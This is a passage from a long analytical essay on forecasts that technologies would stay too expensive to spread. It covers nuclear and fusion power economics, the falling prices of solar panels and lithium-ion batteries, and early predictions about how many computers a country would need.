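total = K · (e^(rn) − 1) / (rn)

At 8% interest, a five-year project costs 23% more than its overnight cost, and a ten-year project costs 53% more. The owner must then recover that total, plus further interest, by selling electricity. The table compares two hypothetical plants, assuming that each runs 90% of the time and pays off its construction cost over 40 years.

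| | Quick, cheap build | Slow, expensive build |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | $2,500 | $6,000 |
| Construction time | 5 years | 10 years |
| Construction cost per megawatt-hour at 8% interest | $33 | $98 |
| Construction cost per megawatt-hour at 3% interest | $15 | $38 |

Electricity from the slow plant with a 3% loan costs only slightly more than electricity from the quick plant with an 8% loan. This helps explain why nuclear power did best where the state owned the utility or backed its loans, as in France, South Korea and China. It also makes the true cost of nuclear power hard to state, because a government that lends at 3% takes on a risk that private lenders would charge for.

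### Where fission spread

Suits's forecast held everywhere through the 1950s, when no reactor could compete with coal. After that, whether it held depended on the country. The table shows rounded shares for 2024, and its verdicts treat his forecast as a prediction that cost would keep fission from spreading in each place.

| Place | Share of electricity from fission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| France | About two-thirds | Failed |
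| South Korea | Nearly a third | Failed |
| United States | Just under a fifth | Undecided |
| China | About 5% | Undecided |
| World | About 9% | Correct so far |

The American case doesn't settle whether nuclear power was too expensive to spread. Utilities built about 100 reactors and then almost stopped, for reasons that included cost, safety rules, slower growth in demand and public fear. China builds reactors cheaply, but they supply a small share of its very large and growing electricity supply. Worldwide, cost has been the main obstacle but not the only one. Italy, for example, closed its reactors after a referendum.

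Some sceptics correctly predicted that nuclear power would be expensive but misidentified the reason. In the 1950s experts thought uranium was scarce and expected fuel to be a large part of the cost. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and most of the money went on construction. In countries where few reactors were built, a forecast based on fuel prices would therefore have the right outcome but the wrong explanation. Strauss's prediction failed in every country, but it does not count as a cost-ceiling forecast because he was promising abundance.

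### Lidsky's argument against fusion

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, had worked on fusion for about 20 years when he published "The Trouble with Fusion" in *Technology Review* in October 1983. He accepted that researchers might well succeed in producing fusion energy, which he called a potential scientific triumph, but he argued that the resulting power plant would be too large, complex, expensive and unreliable to compete. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999) quoted the argument at length and tried to answer it. Weston Stacey was a fusion researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, so his reply shows which of Lidsky's premises a well-informed opponent would dispute.

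Lidsky began with the fuel. Most fusion programmes plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they react far more readily than any other fuel. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron, and the neutron carries away 80% of the energy. Neutrons have no electric charge, so magnetic fields cannot hold them. They fly into the surrounding structure, weaken it and make it radioactive. Stacey agreed, writing that for the same power, a fusion reactor produces about three times as many fast neutrons as a fission reactor, and each has about ten times the energy.

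Lidsky argued from this that the reactor must be large. The fuel is a *plasma*, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. A wall must surround it, followed by a blanket that absorbs neutrons and makes new tritium, a shield, and the magnets that hold the plasma in place. Each layer has a minimum thickness, regardless of how the rest of the reactor is designed.

| Distance in metres | Lidsky | Stacey |
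|---|---|---|
| Centre of plasma to wall | 3 | About 1 |
| Blanket | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Shield | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Magnets | 1 | 1 |
| Total, as each author gave it | 5 | 3 to 4 |

Stacey's version of the fusion reactor has about half the cross-section of Lidsky's, mostly because he expected better control of the plasma and better wall materials. But even by his figures, the region that produces the power would be about ten times as large as in a fission reactor of equal output. He replied that this region is nearly a vacuum, and that buyers care about the cost of electricity rather than its size.

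Lidsky also argued that the wall around the plasma would limit the design. Heat and neutrons must pass through it, and at equal rates of heat transfer it would receive ten times the neutron flux of fuel in a fission reactor. Stacey conceded that with ordinary stainless steel, the innermost few centimetres would need replacing about once a year. Parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last as long as the plant. He hoped new steels and vanadium alloys would make replacement much rarer.

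Lidsky next argued that a fusion plant's complexity would make it unreliable. "Fusion reactors will be much more complex devices than fission reactors," he wrote, as quoted in Fifth Estate's *Fusion Power*. He pointed out that one machine would contain nearly the highest temperatures on Earth, in the plasma, and nearly the lowest, in the magnets. Stacey called that disingenuous, since the solid parts would be cooler than the fuel in a fission reactor, and noted that modern airliners are complex and work well. But he admitted that reliability remained an open question. Reliability matters a great deal for cost because a plant that is expensive to build and cheap to fuel has to run almost all the time. If repairs cut its running time from 90% to 50%, the construction cost per unit of electricity rises by 80%.

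Lidsky's last premise was that a new power source had to be significantly better than existing ones to succeed in the market, and that fusion with deuterium and tritium could not be. "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it," he wrote. Stacey's own projections partly support him. Stacey projected that in the mid-twenty-first century fusion electricity would cost about 25% more than coal power, 50% more than power from advanced fission reactors and twice as much as gas power. But Stacey thought that better plasma physics had already halved the projected cost and that the improvement would continue. Carbon taxes and cheaper waste disposal might also help fusion. So the two men disagreed more about whether projected costs would keep falling than about whether the designs of their own day could compete.

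Stacey also pointed out that the turbines, buildings and other ordinary equipment in a fission plant usually cost more than the reactor, and that a fusion plant that makes steam would need much the same equipment. If the reactor accounts for 40% of a fission plant's cost, a fusion reactor that cost twice as much would raise the total by 40%, which is bad but perhaps not prohibitive, while a free one would lower it by only 40%. *Tech I'm skeptical of and why*, a critical survey of new technologies, goes further and argues that a steam-making fusion plant can probably be ruled out, because fission already makes heat from neutrons with simpler equipment and still struggles to compete.

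### How fusion companies answer

Private companies now lead much of the fusion effort, and they have more money than Lidsky's colleagues ever expected from investors. The industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026). The companies' designs can be read as responses to Lidsky, and each addresses some of his premises better than others.

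Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, relies on stronger magnets. Its planned power plant, ARC, is a *tokamak*, which holds plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Fusion power rises with about the fourth power of the field's strength, so a field 1.8 times as strong gives roughly ten times the power. According to iConnect007, the MIT team that first designed ARC estimated that it would match ITER, a giant international tokamak in France, at about half the diameter and a fraction of the cost. ITER was expected to cost around $40 billion.

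This deals well with the problem of size but makes the wall problem harder. Halving a machine's diameter cuts its wall area to about a quarter, so at the same power about four times as many neutrons hit each square metre. ARC's designers plan to replace the inner vessel regularly, which again raises the question of how often the plant would have to stop.

Helion Energy, a company near Seattle, plans to avoid steam by drawing electricity directly from the magnetic effects of an expanding plasma. It says this will be cheaper and more efficient than its rivals' approach, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). If it works, Helion would need no turbine, and its costs could fall below the minimum that ordinary plant equipment sets for its competitors. Its fuel, deuterium and helium-3, also releases fewer neutrons, much as Lidsky recommended.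 But such fuels are harder to burn, and Stacey calculated that at the same plasma pressure any alternative to deuterium and tritium gives 50 to 100 times less power per cubic metre.

Fusion must deliver power for less than about $100 per megawatt-hour to find a market, according to MCJ's *From Lab to Grid*. Modular designs could help, since they have made other kinds of repeated construction faster and cheaper, and slow, expensive construction was the main failing of American fission. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* notes that fusion plants will not come under the American rules for fission reactors, and suggests this could matter more for their economics than any advance in physics. That is plausible, since late rule changes hurt fission projects, but lighter rules would not make the machine simpler.

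Google and Microsoft have agreed to buy future fusion power, according to the Kleinman Center's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid*. These agreements suggest that some early customers will accept an unusual supplier to get steady, clean electricity, but they do not show what that electricity will cost to make.

### How fast fusion could become cheaper

The first fusion plants, like most first plants, will probably be expensive, so much depends on the learning rate, which is how quickly costs fall as more plants are built. Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to estimate it in *Fusion power experience rates are overestimated*. Tang says the study provides the first range based on evidence, and that earlier studies assumed much faster learning than is sensible. According to IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, the study concluded that costs will probably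 fall more slowly than earlier work predicted. Because no commercial fusion plants exist, researchers can't measure the learning rate directly and have to estimate it by judging which existing technologies fusion resembles.

Suppose the first commercial plant produces electricity at a cost 50% above the market price, the same gap Stacey projected between fusion and advanced fission. The experience curve then gives how many plants companies must build in total before the cost falls to that price.

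| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | About 4 |
| 10% | 3.8 | About 14 |
| 5% | 7.9 | About 240 |
| 2% | 20.1 | About 1.1 million |

At 20%, a few enthusiastic buyers could cover the full cost. At 5%, more than half as many plants as there are fission reactors operating today would need subsidies, and at 2% the gap would never close in practice. The table also assumes a constant market price. Solar power with batteries is becoming cheaper, so the price that fusion has to match may fall while fusion companies are still learning. *Is fusion too late?* (Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for Europe. Its lead author works for Marvel Fusion, a fusion company, so the concern exists within the industry too.

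Dennis Whyte and Andrew Lo of MIT have proposed a way to test whether a fusion plant would be profitable before anyone builds it. Physicists use Q for the energy fusion releases divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Whyte and Lo's "economic Q" divides what a plant earns over its lifetime by what its owner spends on it, so it must exceed one for the plant to make a profit. MIT (2026) lists construction cost, the durability of components and the efficiency of converting fusion power into a saleable product among the factors that affect it. Lidsky had similar concerns, but economic Q lets a designer see how much a longer-lasting wall would be worth. Lo told MIT Sloan that fusion would not get the funding it needs unless someone translated its engineering into economics.

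### Why fusion remains undecided

Lidsky predicted that nobody would want a fusion plant even if researchers produced one. The absence of fusion plants today is not evidence for his forecast, because companies have not yet built a working plant, let alone rejected one as too expensive.

Fusion also only partly meets the test of feasibility. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the small fuel target. By April 2025 it was getting 8.6 megajoules from about 2 megajoules of laser light, according to ASME's *Fusion Time*. But the lasers waste most of the electricity they use. According to a Belfer Center analysis, the facility falls short of a practical power source by a much larger factor than the best tokamaks do. Gullström reported in *Fusionsboom* (2026) that several light bulbs ran on fusion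 technology in June 2026, but that no reactor had yet produced more electricity than it consumed.

The next milestone may come from SPARC, a test machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. In August 2026, the company's chief executive said it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). The company expects SPARC to be the second machine to reach a Q above one (Shankland, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, 2026). SPARC will not generate electricity, so success would support the physics but would not address most of Lidsky's argument.

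Informed observers have not settled the question of cost either. Brian Potter, who writes about construction and industry, concluded that "a strong case can be made either way", as quoted in *R U looking for a primer on fusion power?* (2024). *Tech I'm skeptical of and why* quotes him as concluding that nobody will want a reactor by the time it is ready, but he was describing the pessimists' case. Helion had planned to generate electricity from its first 50-megawatt plant by 2028, and now aims for full power by the end of 2030. Nobody will know how often such a plant's parts wear out until one has run for some years.

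## Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries

The first buyers of solar cells and lithium-ion batteries cared little about cost. Solar cells found their first market in satellites in 1958, and Sony put lithium-ion batteries into camcorders in 1991. A solar panel, or *module*, holds silicon cells that turn sunlight into electricity. Makers price panels per watt of peak output, which is roughly what a panel produces at noon on a clear day, and batteries per kilowatt-hour of storage. Factories can make both products by the million, yet many well-informed people doubted that either would become cheap enough to matter. Some of them made forecasts with specific numbers and dates.

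### What experts expected in 2007

In *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008) asked 18 specialists how likely solar panels were to reach $1.20 and $0.30 per watt by 2030 and by 2050. Bulk buyers were then paying about $3.50 per watt. The specialists came from companies, universities and national laboratories, and included Richard Swanson of the panel maker SunPower and Martin Green, a leading inventor of silicon cells. They considered 26 technologies and then gave odds that any technology at all would reach each price.

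| Price per watt | Odds of reaching it by 2030 | Odds by 2050 | Year world wholesale prices crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | All 18 said at least 70%, and most were certain | Higher still | 2011 |
| $0.30 | 7 of 18 said better than even | 10 of 18 said better than even | 2018 |

Buyers behind tariffs, as in the United States, paid more and crossed the lower line later.

The researchers estimated that solar needed to reach the $0.30 threshold to compete as a large-scale source of low-carbon electricity. When the first experts told them this was "way too low", they added $1.20 as a more realistic target. One expert said "a buck-twenty is easy" but getting under a dollar would be hard.

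The researchers assumed that wiring, mounting and installation would cost as much as the panel, so a panel priced at $0.30 per watt would cost $0.60 per watt installed. The owner has to recover about 12.5% of that, or 7.5 cents, each year. A watt of panel produces 1.3 kilowatt-hours a year, so the electricity would cost roughly $60 per megawatt-hour, close to the cost of wind or nuclear power at the time. At $1.20 per watt for the panel, it would cost about $240. The researchers concluded from these figures and the experts' odds that solar might struggle to compete for bulk power over the next 40 years, though it would keep growing in smaller markets.

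This is nearly a complete cost-ceiling forecast, and it failed. Prices fell below the lower threshold 12 years before the nearer date. In late July 2026 the benchmark export price for Chinese panels was $0.109 per watt, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). Of the 18 experts, 11 gave even odds or worse for 2030, so as a group they were too pessimistic. One outcome can't refute a probability, though, so an expert who gave 40% odds was not exactly wrong.

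Misleading price data were part of the problem. Panel prices had stopped falling as expected over the previous decade, although capacity had grown almost tenfold. Curtright and colleagues suggested that either silicon was temporarily short or the industry was learning more slowly as it matured. Either way, they thought it would probably take a new class of device to get below $1. In a December 2008 memo, *Global Photovoltaic Market Trend Analysis*, Ryan Wiser blamed expensive silicon and demand that had outrun supply. Profit margins had widened along the whole supply chain, and manufacturers were planning large expansions. The price was therefore well above what panels needed to cost. New factories opened, the shortage ended, and ordinary crystalline silicon panels fell below $1 within about three years.

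The threshold was also too strict. If the researchers had assumed financing at 5% a year instead of 12%, their estimate for the cost of electricity from $0.30-per-watt panels would have fallen from $60 per megawatt-hour to $35. Developers of large solar farms later got cheap financing and started winning contracts before panels reached $0.30 per watt.

Bosetti, Catenacci and colleagues (2012) surveyed 16 European experts and concluded, in *The future prospect of PV and CSP solar technologies*, that solar would not compete with fossil fuels by 2030 without a carbon price. In 2020 developers offered solar power in Abu Dhabi, which had no carbon price, for about $13.50 per megawatt-hour, well below the cost of power from a new gas plant. The forecast has therefore already failed, at least in very sunny places.

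### 2,905 projections that were all too high

Climate policy relies heavily on *integrated assessment models*, computer models that combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections that nine teams had made with these models. Each projection gave a yearly rate at which the cost of installed solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

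| | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Largest projection | Under 6% | Under 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

The figure of 2,905 overstates the failure. Nine teams produced these results by running their models many times under different assumptions, and they shared much of their data, so the results are closer to nine opinions than to thousands. The modellers also call them projections rather than forecasts. Even so, the actual fall was far outside a range that should have covered the plausible futures, and governments used the models to judge what cutting emissions would cost.

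The errors all went in one direction partly because of how the models work. Many calculate the cheapest energy supply assuming perfect knowledge of the future. If building solar panels makes later panels cheaper, the solution to such a model can include far more panels at once than anyone could install. To prevent this, modellers cap the growth of solar or set a floor on its cost. Way and colleagues plotted floors that modellers had adopted between 1997 and 2020 and found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They knew of no evidence for setting such floors. Limits added to prevent absurd results thus became predictions about the world, though no one had to defend them as predictions.

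### The International Energy Agency's record

The central scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) 2010 *World Energy Outlook* had the world reaching about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than ten times as much. Later editions of the annual report repeated the mistake. Each one updated its starting point to the latest installation figures and projected that annual installations would stay nearly flat, but they kept climbing.

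The agency replied that its main scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any single edition, since governments later adopted new subsidies. It works less well for the whole series, because an unbiased method should sometimes have produced estimates that were too high. In his Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), Benjamin Wagenvoort likewise writes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

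A forecaster might predict few solar installations because they expect grids or permits, rather than cost, to hold solar back. But cost was part of the IEA's error. Way and colleagues looked only at the agency's most optimistic past scenarios and found that even these consistently overestimated the cost of solar electricity.

### Why panels became cheap

The IEA counts 634 gigawatts of solar for 2025, or roughly a billion panels, nearly all of them similar. A manufacturer can try a new coating or a thinner wafer on one production line, measure the result within weeks and copy it to every other line. If the change fails, the company loses a batch of cells. A reactor builder who tries something new may wait ten years for the result. Installing solar panels also takes little skilled work on site, which is where American nuclear projects lost so much money.

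Government support helped create buyers for solar panels while they were still expensive. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies built factories to serve the German market, and China began subsidising solar at home on a large scale around 2011. Curtright and colleagues had advised governments to be careful about subsidising installation. They estimated that a tenfold increase in American installations would cost around $14 billion a year, about ten times as much as a tenfold increase in research. Yet most of the experts they interviewed thought that installing more panels would do more to lower the price. Nobody can know what the same money would have achieved in research, but the experts' view has held up better than Curtright and colleagues' advice.

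Gregory Nemet tried to identify the causes by building a cost model of panel manufacturing instead of fitting a curve. An early version appeared as *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*. In the journal article that followed in 2006, Nemet attributed about 43% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels and 12% to cheaper silicon. Nemet argued that practice on the production line explained little of this, because firms built bigger plants when they expected to sell more, and much of the gain in efficiency came from research. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) extended the analysis to 2012 and found that economies of scale mattered more after 2001.

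Chinese manufacturers then produced panels on a much larger scale. They moved to larger wafers, some with nearly twice the area of the old standard, and cut them with diamond-coated wire, which wastes less silicon. They clustered near their suppliers and had easy access to credit. Dozens of firms competed to sell almost identical products, so most of the savings went to buyers.

The experience curve can be applied to the period since the 2007 survey. Cumulative installations rose from about 9 gigawatts at the end of 2007 to some 3,000 in mid-2026, a factor of 333, or 8.4 doublings. The Chinese export price of $0.109 is about $0.07 in 2007 dollars, so the price fell from $3.50 by a factor of 50. This gives

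b = ln 50 / ln 333 ≈ 0.67

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.67) ≈ 37%

That is nearly double the long-run rate of about 20%. At 20%, the price in 2026 would have been about $0.54 in 2007 dollars, still above the lower threshold. Some of the difference comes from the choice of endpoints. The shortage of silicon inflated the 2007 price, while oversupply has recently pushed Chinese manufacturers into selling at a loss. The calculation also compares an American bulk price with an export price at a Chinese port. Comparing $2.00 with $0.09 may be fairer, but the learning rate is still about 31%. Costs fell unusually fast in these years, and a forecaster who trusted the long-run curve would also have been too cautious.

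### Batteries for plug-in cars

In December 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, expected the cost of lithium-ion battery packs for plug-in hybrid cars to fall by about a third by 2020 and more slowly afterwards. These cars run on a rechargeable battery for short trips and on petrol after that. The committee thought decades would pass before fuel savings repaid their higher price.

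The committee reasoned that the steep early fall in cost was over because manufacturers already made lithium-ion cells in huge numbers for laptops and phones. This was sensible, since experience curves do flatten in this way. But a 60 kilowatt-hour car battery stores as much as about a thousand laptop batteries, so once cars began to sell, production quickly doubled several more times despite the large starting base.

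The research firm BloombergNEF's yearly survey found that the average price of a battery pack fell by 89% in real terms between 2010 and 2020. A chart published by Colin McKerracher, the firm's head of clean transport, shows the price falling from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. The survey covers all kinds of packs, and a plug-in hybrid's small battery costs more per kilowatt-hour than a large one. That could explain a modest gap between the forecast and the survey, but not the gap between a third and 89%, so the cost forecast failed.

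The same committee's sales forecast may prove more accurate. It thought 13 million plug-in cars on American roads by 2030 was realistic and 40 million was the maximum possible. Americans had bought somewhat under 8 million by the end of 2025, so 13 million no longer looks low. In China, where batteries and cars are cheaper, about half of new cars are now plug-ins. If American sales stay modest, the cost of making batteries is unlikely to be the reason.

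Battery prices rose in 2026, for only the second time since the survey began. The figures below come from Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The 2025 prices are either adjusted for inflation or calculated from the reported changes.

| Price per kilowatt-hour | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packs, world average | $111 | $117 | +5% |
| Electric-car packs | $102 | $104 | +2% |
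| Packs for stationary storage | $72 | $89 | +23% |
| All packs, China | $86 | $88 | +2% |
| All packs, North America | $125 | $145 | +16% |
| All packs, Europe | $135 | $130 | −4% |

Demand for stationary storage, mostly in China, exceeded the supply of lithium iron phosphate cells, the cheapest common type. Materials also became more expensive, and tariffs raised American prices. China cut the tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September, according to 陆 (2026), in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*. BloombergNEF failed to predict the rise. Its forecast a year earlier of $105 for 2026, reported in EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025), was about 8% too low after adjusting for inflation.

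The increase is small beside the fall that came before it. Storage packs became 45% cheaper in 2025 (ESS News, *BNEF: Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall to $108/kWh*), so even at $89 they cost about a third less than in 2024. The average pack is still 92% cheaper in real terms than in 2010 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). Evelina Stoikou of BloombergNEF expects prices to keep falling, but more gradually. She told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, that shifts in policy or supply can move prices for a year or so but usually don't change the direction over five or ten years. The price of lithium carbonate, an important raw material, already gives her view some support. An executive at the storage company Envision, quoted by 陆, estimates that it has dropped from a recent peak of about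 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000.

### Panel prices and installations in 2026

Panel prices have moved in different directions in different markets. In China, manufacturers faced higher costs in the third quarter of 2026, but weak demand kept them from passing on the full increase, and export prices at the end of September were below those of early July (SMM, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). Export prices slipped again in November as companies cleared old stock before a stricter efficiency standard took effect (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip*, 2026). European prices rose in October after falling for two months (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026).

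American buyers pay far more. In July the median price of a panel assembled in the United States was $0.30 per watt (Casey, *‘Wait-and-see’ approach driving stability in US module prices, according to Anza*, 2026). The government then imposed tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows it to restrict imports on grounds of national security, and by December the price had passed $0.40 (*US module prices reach over $0.40/W after Section 232 rules*, 2026). That is nearly four times the Chinese export price in July, but the gap is a poor measure of what it costs to make a panel. If the experts in the 2007 survey were thinking in 2007 dollars, their $0.30 threshold would be about $0.48 today, so $0.40 is still below it.

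Forecasters expect installations to fall too. According to Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, the IEA expects 547 gigawatts in 2026, down 14% from 634 in 2025 and the first drop in more than a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556, Øvrebø reports. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*, gives a higher total for 2025. But the research company GlobalData dates the last fall to 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

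For once, forecasters had been too optimistic about solar. In August, BloombergNEF still expected 649 gigawatts of new solar worldwide in 2026, but it has since cut that forecast to 556. Nearly three-quarters of the cut came from China, where it now expects 243 gigawatts, down from 383 the year before, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

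Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, but only slowly. The IEA projects 632 gigawatts for 2030, about the same as in 2025. The IEA's record is a reason to doubt another flat projection, although BloombergNEF's figure is close, at 658. If they are right and the world adds about 600 gigawatts a year, cumulative installations will take about five years to double again, compared with an average of 2.2 years since 2007. At a learning rate of 20%, prices would then fall by a little over 4% a year, instead of almost 10%.

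### Solar power loses value as it spreads

The slump in China came while panels were extremely cheap, so high prices can hardly have caused it. Chinese solar farms used to receive fixed payments for their electricity, but under rules introduced in 2025, new ones have to sell on the open market. They earn far less there because other solar farms in the region sell at the same hours.

Some sceptics had warned about this for years, and it is a much better argument than the claim that panels would stay expensive. Curtright and colleagues had themselves pointed out that demand for electricity can peak when there is little sun. Economists measure the problem with the *value factor*:

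value factor = average price solar power earns / average market price

When solar is rare, it often earns more than the average electricity price because it produces during the day, when demand is high. As more panels are installed, the added midday supply lowers the price at those hours, sometimes below zero. Lion Hirth (2013) estimated that at a 15% share of the electricity supply, solar's value factor (the average price it earns divided by the average market price) could fall to between 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the average market price is $60 per megawatt-hour and solar power costs $40 to produce. At a value factor of 1.1, the owner earns $66 per megawatt-hour and makes a $26 profit, but at 0.6 the owner earns $36 and loses $4.

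The threshold P in a cost-ceiling forecast falls as the technology spreads, so solar can meet today's threshold and still be too expensive for the next round of buyers. Varun Sivaram and Shayle Kann (2016) argued that solar would need to cost only $0.25 per watt by 2050, including installation, for its cost to stay below its falling value. Panels alone now cost less than half of that in China, but the costs of land, wiring and labour have not fallen nearly as fast.

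Batteries partly overcome this objection, because their owners buy electricity at midday, which raises the price solar farms receive, and sell it in the evening. A four-hour battery could deliver power for $78 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 27% less than a year earlier, and BloombergNEF expected $58 by 2035, according to Energy Connects' *Costs of Big Batteries Are Tumbling and Can Boost Clean Power*. The think tank Ember concluded in December 2025 that batteries had become cheap enough to make solar *dispatchable*, meaning available when people want it, as Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* reported. Buyers seem to agree, since BloombergNEF forecast that storage installations would grow by 45% in 2026 despite the higher prices (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*).

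However, a battery has to be used often to pay for itself. According to 陆, a storage plant charges and discharges about 350 times a year in the better Chinese regions, but only 150 to 250 times in most. At 200 cycles a year, the capital cost of each delivered megawatt-hour is 75% higher than at 350. Storing summer solar power for winter in a lithium-ion battery would be far too expensive, because the battery would complete only one cycle a year. Batteries are therefore much more useful for solar power in India or Chile, where the sun is fairly reliable all year, than in northern Europe.

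Cells are only part of the cost of a storage system. A Tesla Megapack, a container-sized battery for the grid, costs about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation, against $89 for the average rack of cells, so even free cells would lower its price by only about a third. The other costs may set a floor on the price, as installation costs do for wind power, but any such floor is well below what American buyers now pay, since complete Chinese systems sold for about a third of the American price in 2025.

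Solar supplied roughly 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, about the same share as nuclear power, so that figure alone can't justify calling one a success and the other a failure. But they face different limits. New reactors remain too expensive for most countries, whereas solar has passed a fifth of the supply in places as different as Spain and Chile, where it is now limited mainly by the time of day when it generates power. A forecaster who said in 2007 that panels would stay too expensive for bulk power was wrong, but one who said that solar would struggle to supply most of a country's electricity because the sun sets could still be right.

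## Computers

Around 1950, some leading experts on electronic computers expected a whole country to need only a few. Half a century later, other experts predicted that computer chips would stop improving because chip factories had become too expensive. Both forecasts depended on a guess about how much computing people would want if it became cheap.

### A handful of machines for a nation

Howard Aiken designed the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator, a huge electromechanical machine that made the American newspapers in August 1944. Popular accounts say he predicted that the United States would need only a few computers, with figures ranging from two or three to eight or ten. In *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (1998), the historian I. Bernard Cohen found documentary evidence that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but he was talking about a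 special kind of use, not everything the country might do with computers. The popular version is therefore only a little more reliable than the line attributed to Thomas Watson. Aiken's actual remark was also about how much work there was for the machines rather than what they cost, so it wasn't a prediction that computers would stay too expensive to spread.

Aiken had a narrow idea of what one machine could do. *Bessie*, a history of his calculator, quotes him as saying in 1956 that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one for a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". On this view, each kind of work needs its own kind of machine, so a scientific computer has only scientific customers.

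Lord Bowden told the House of Lords that he had been the first person anywhere to try to sell computers commercially, according to Hansard (1966). He had asked for advice from Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge professor who had built Britain's first differential analysers (mechanical machines for solving equations). In an account reproduced on the personal website Aldermary, Bowden recalled that Hartree thought three machines then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need, and that nobody else would need a computer or be able to afford one. Bowden also remembered Hartree saying that only professional mathematicians could be trusted to use them.

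Bowden told this story some twenty years later, and it makes the salesman look good. LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* gives a different version, dated 1950, in which Hartree allowed for a fourth machine in Scotland and did not mention cost. The number is nearly the same in both versions, so it is fairly reliable. The claim that nobody else could afford a machine depends on Bowden's memory.

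The estimate was less foolish than it sounds. According to *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a sales text for Bowden's product, a person with a desk calculator could do about 500 long multiplications in a working day, and the machine could do that many in about two seconds. In an eight-hour day, one computer could therefore match 14,400 people. Three could match about 43,000, and it was hard to think of enough mathematics to keep them busy.

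Hartree also knew that businesses were interested. In May 1947 he invited staff from the catering company Lyons, who were looking into electronic calculators for office work, to meet him in Cambridge, according to *Early British Computers*. Lyons later built LEO, the first computer used for business, as a commercial version of EDSAC, Cambridge's scientific machine. So the coincidence Aiken called amazing had already happened when he described it, and Hartree had helped bring it about.

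### What the makers expected

Cuthbert Hurd, who wanted IBM to build a large scientific computer, complained that throughout 1950 the company's planners told him no computer could ever be marketed at more than $1,000 a month, according to *The machine that built IBM* (2026). His machine, later called the IBM 701, would have to rent for eight to fifteen times as much. IBM built it anyway and received far more orders than it had expected. The planners were right that computers would be expensive, but they badly underestimated what some customers would pay.

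IBM's next forecast was for the 650, a smaller machine that rented for less than $4,000 a month.

| IBM 650 | Machines |
|---|---|
| IBM's original forecast | 50 |
| Installed by mid-1955 | More than 75 |
| Installed a year later | 300 |
| Made by 1962 | Nearly 2,000 |

IBM's forecast of demand for the 650 was too low by a factor of about 40, according to figures from Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* and History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"*. IBM probably didn't misjudge the cost, because it set the rent itself. It must have underestimated how many customers had work that justified the rent. IBM did expect customers to learn programming, since it said at the launch that the 650 would help familiarise business with stored programs. Hartree's view that computers were only for mathematicians ruled this out.

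### How far the cost of a calculation fell

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of calculations since 1850. His unit is the work a person does by hand in one second, assuming that adding two five-digit numbers takes seven seconds and multiplying them takes 80. He divided each machine's yearly cost, including capital and operation, by the number of units it could deliver in 2,000 hours. A typical computer of the 1950s delivered about 118,000 units a second.

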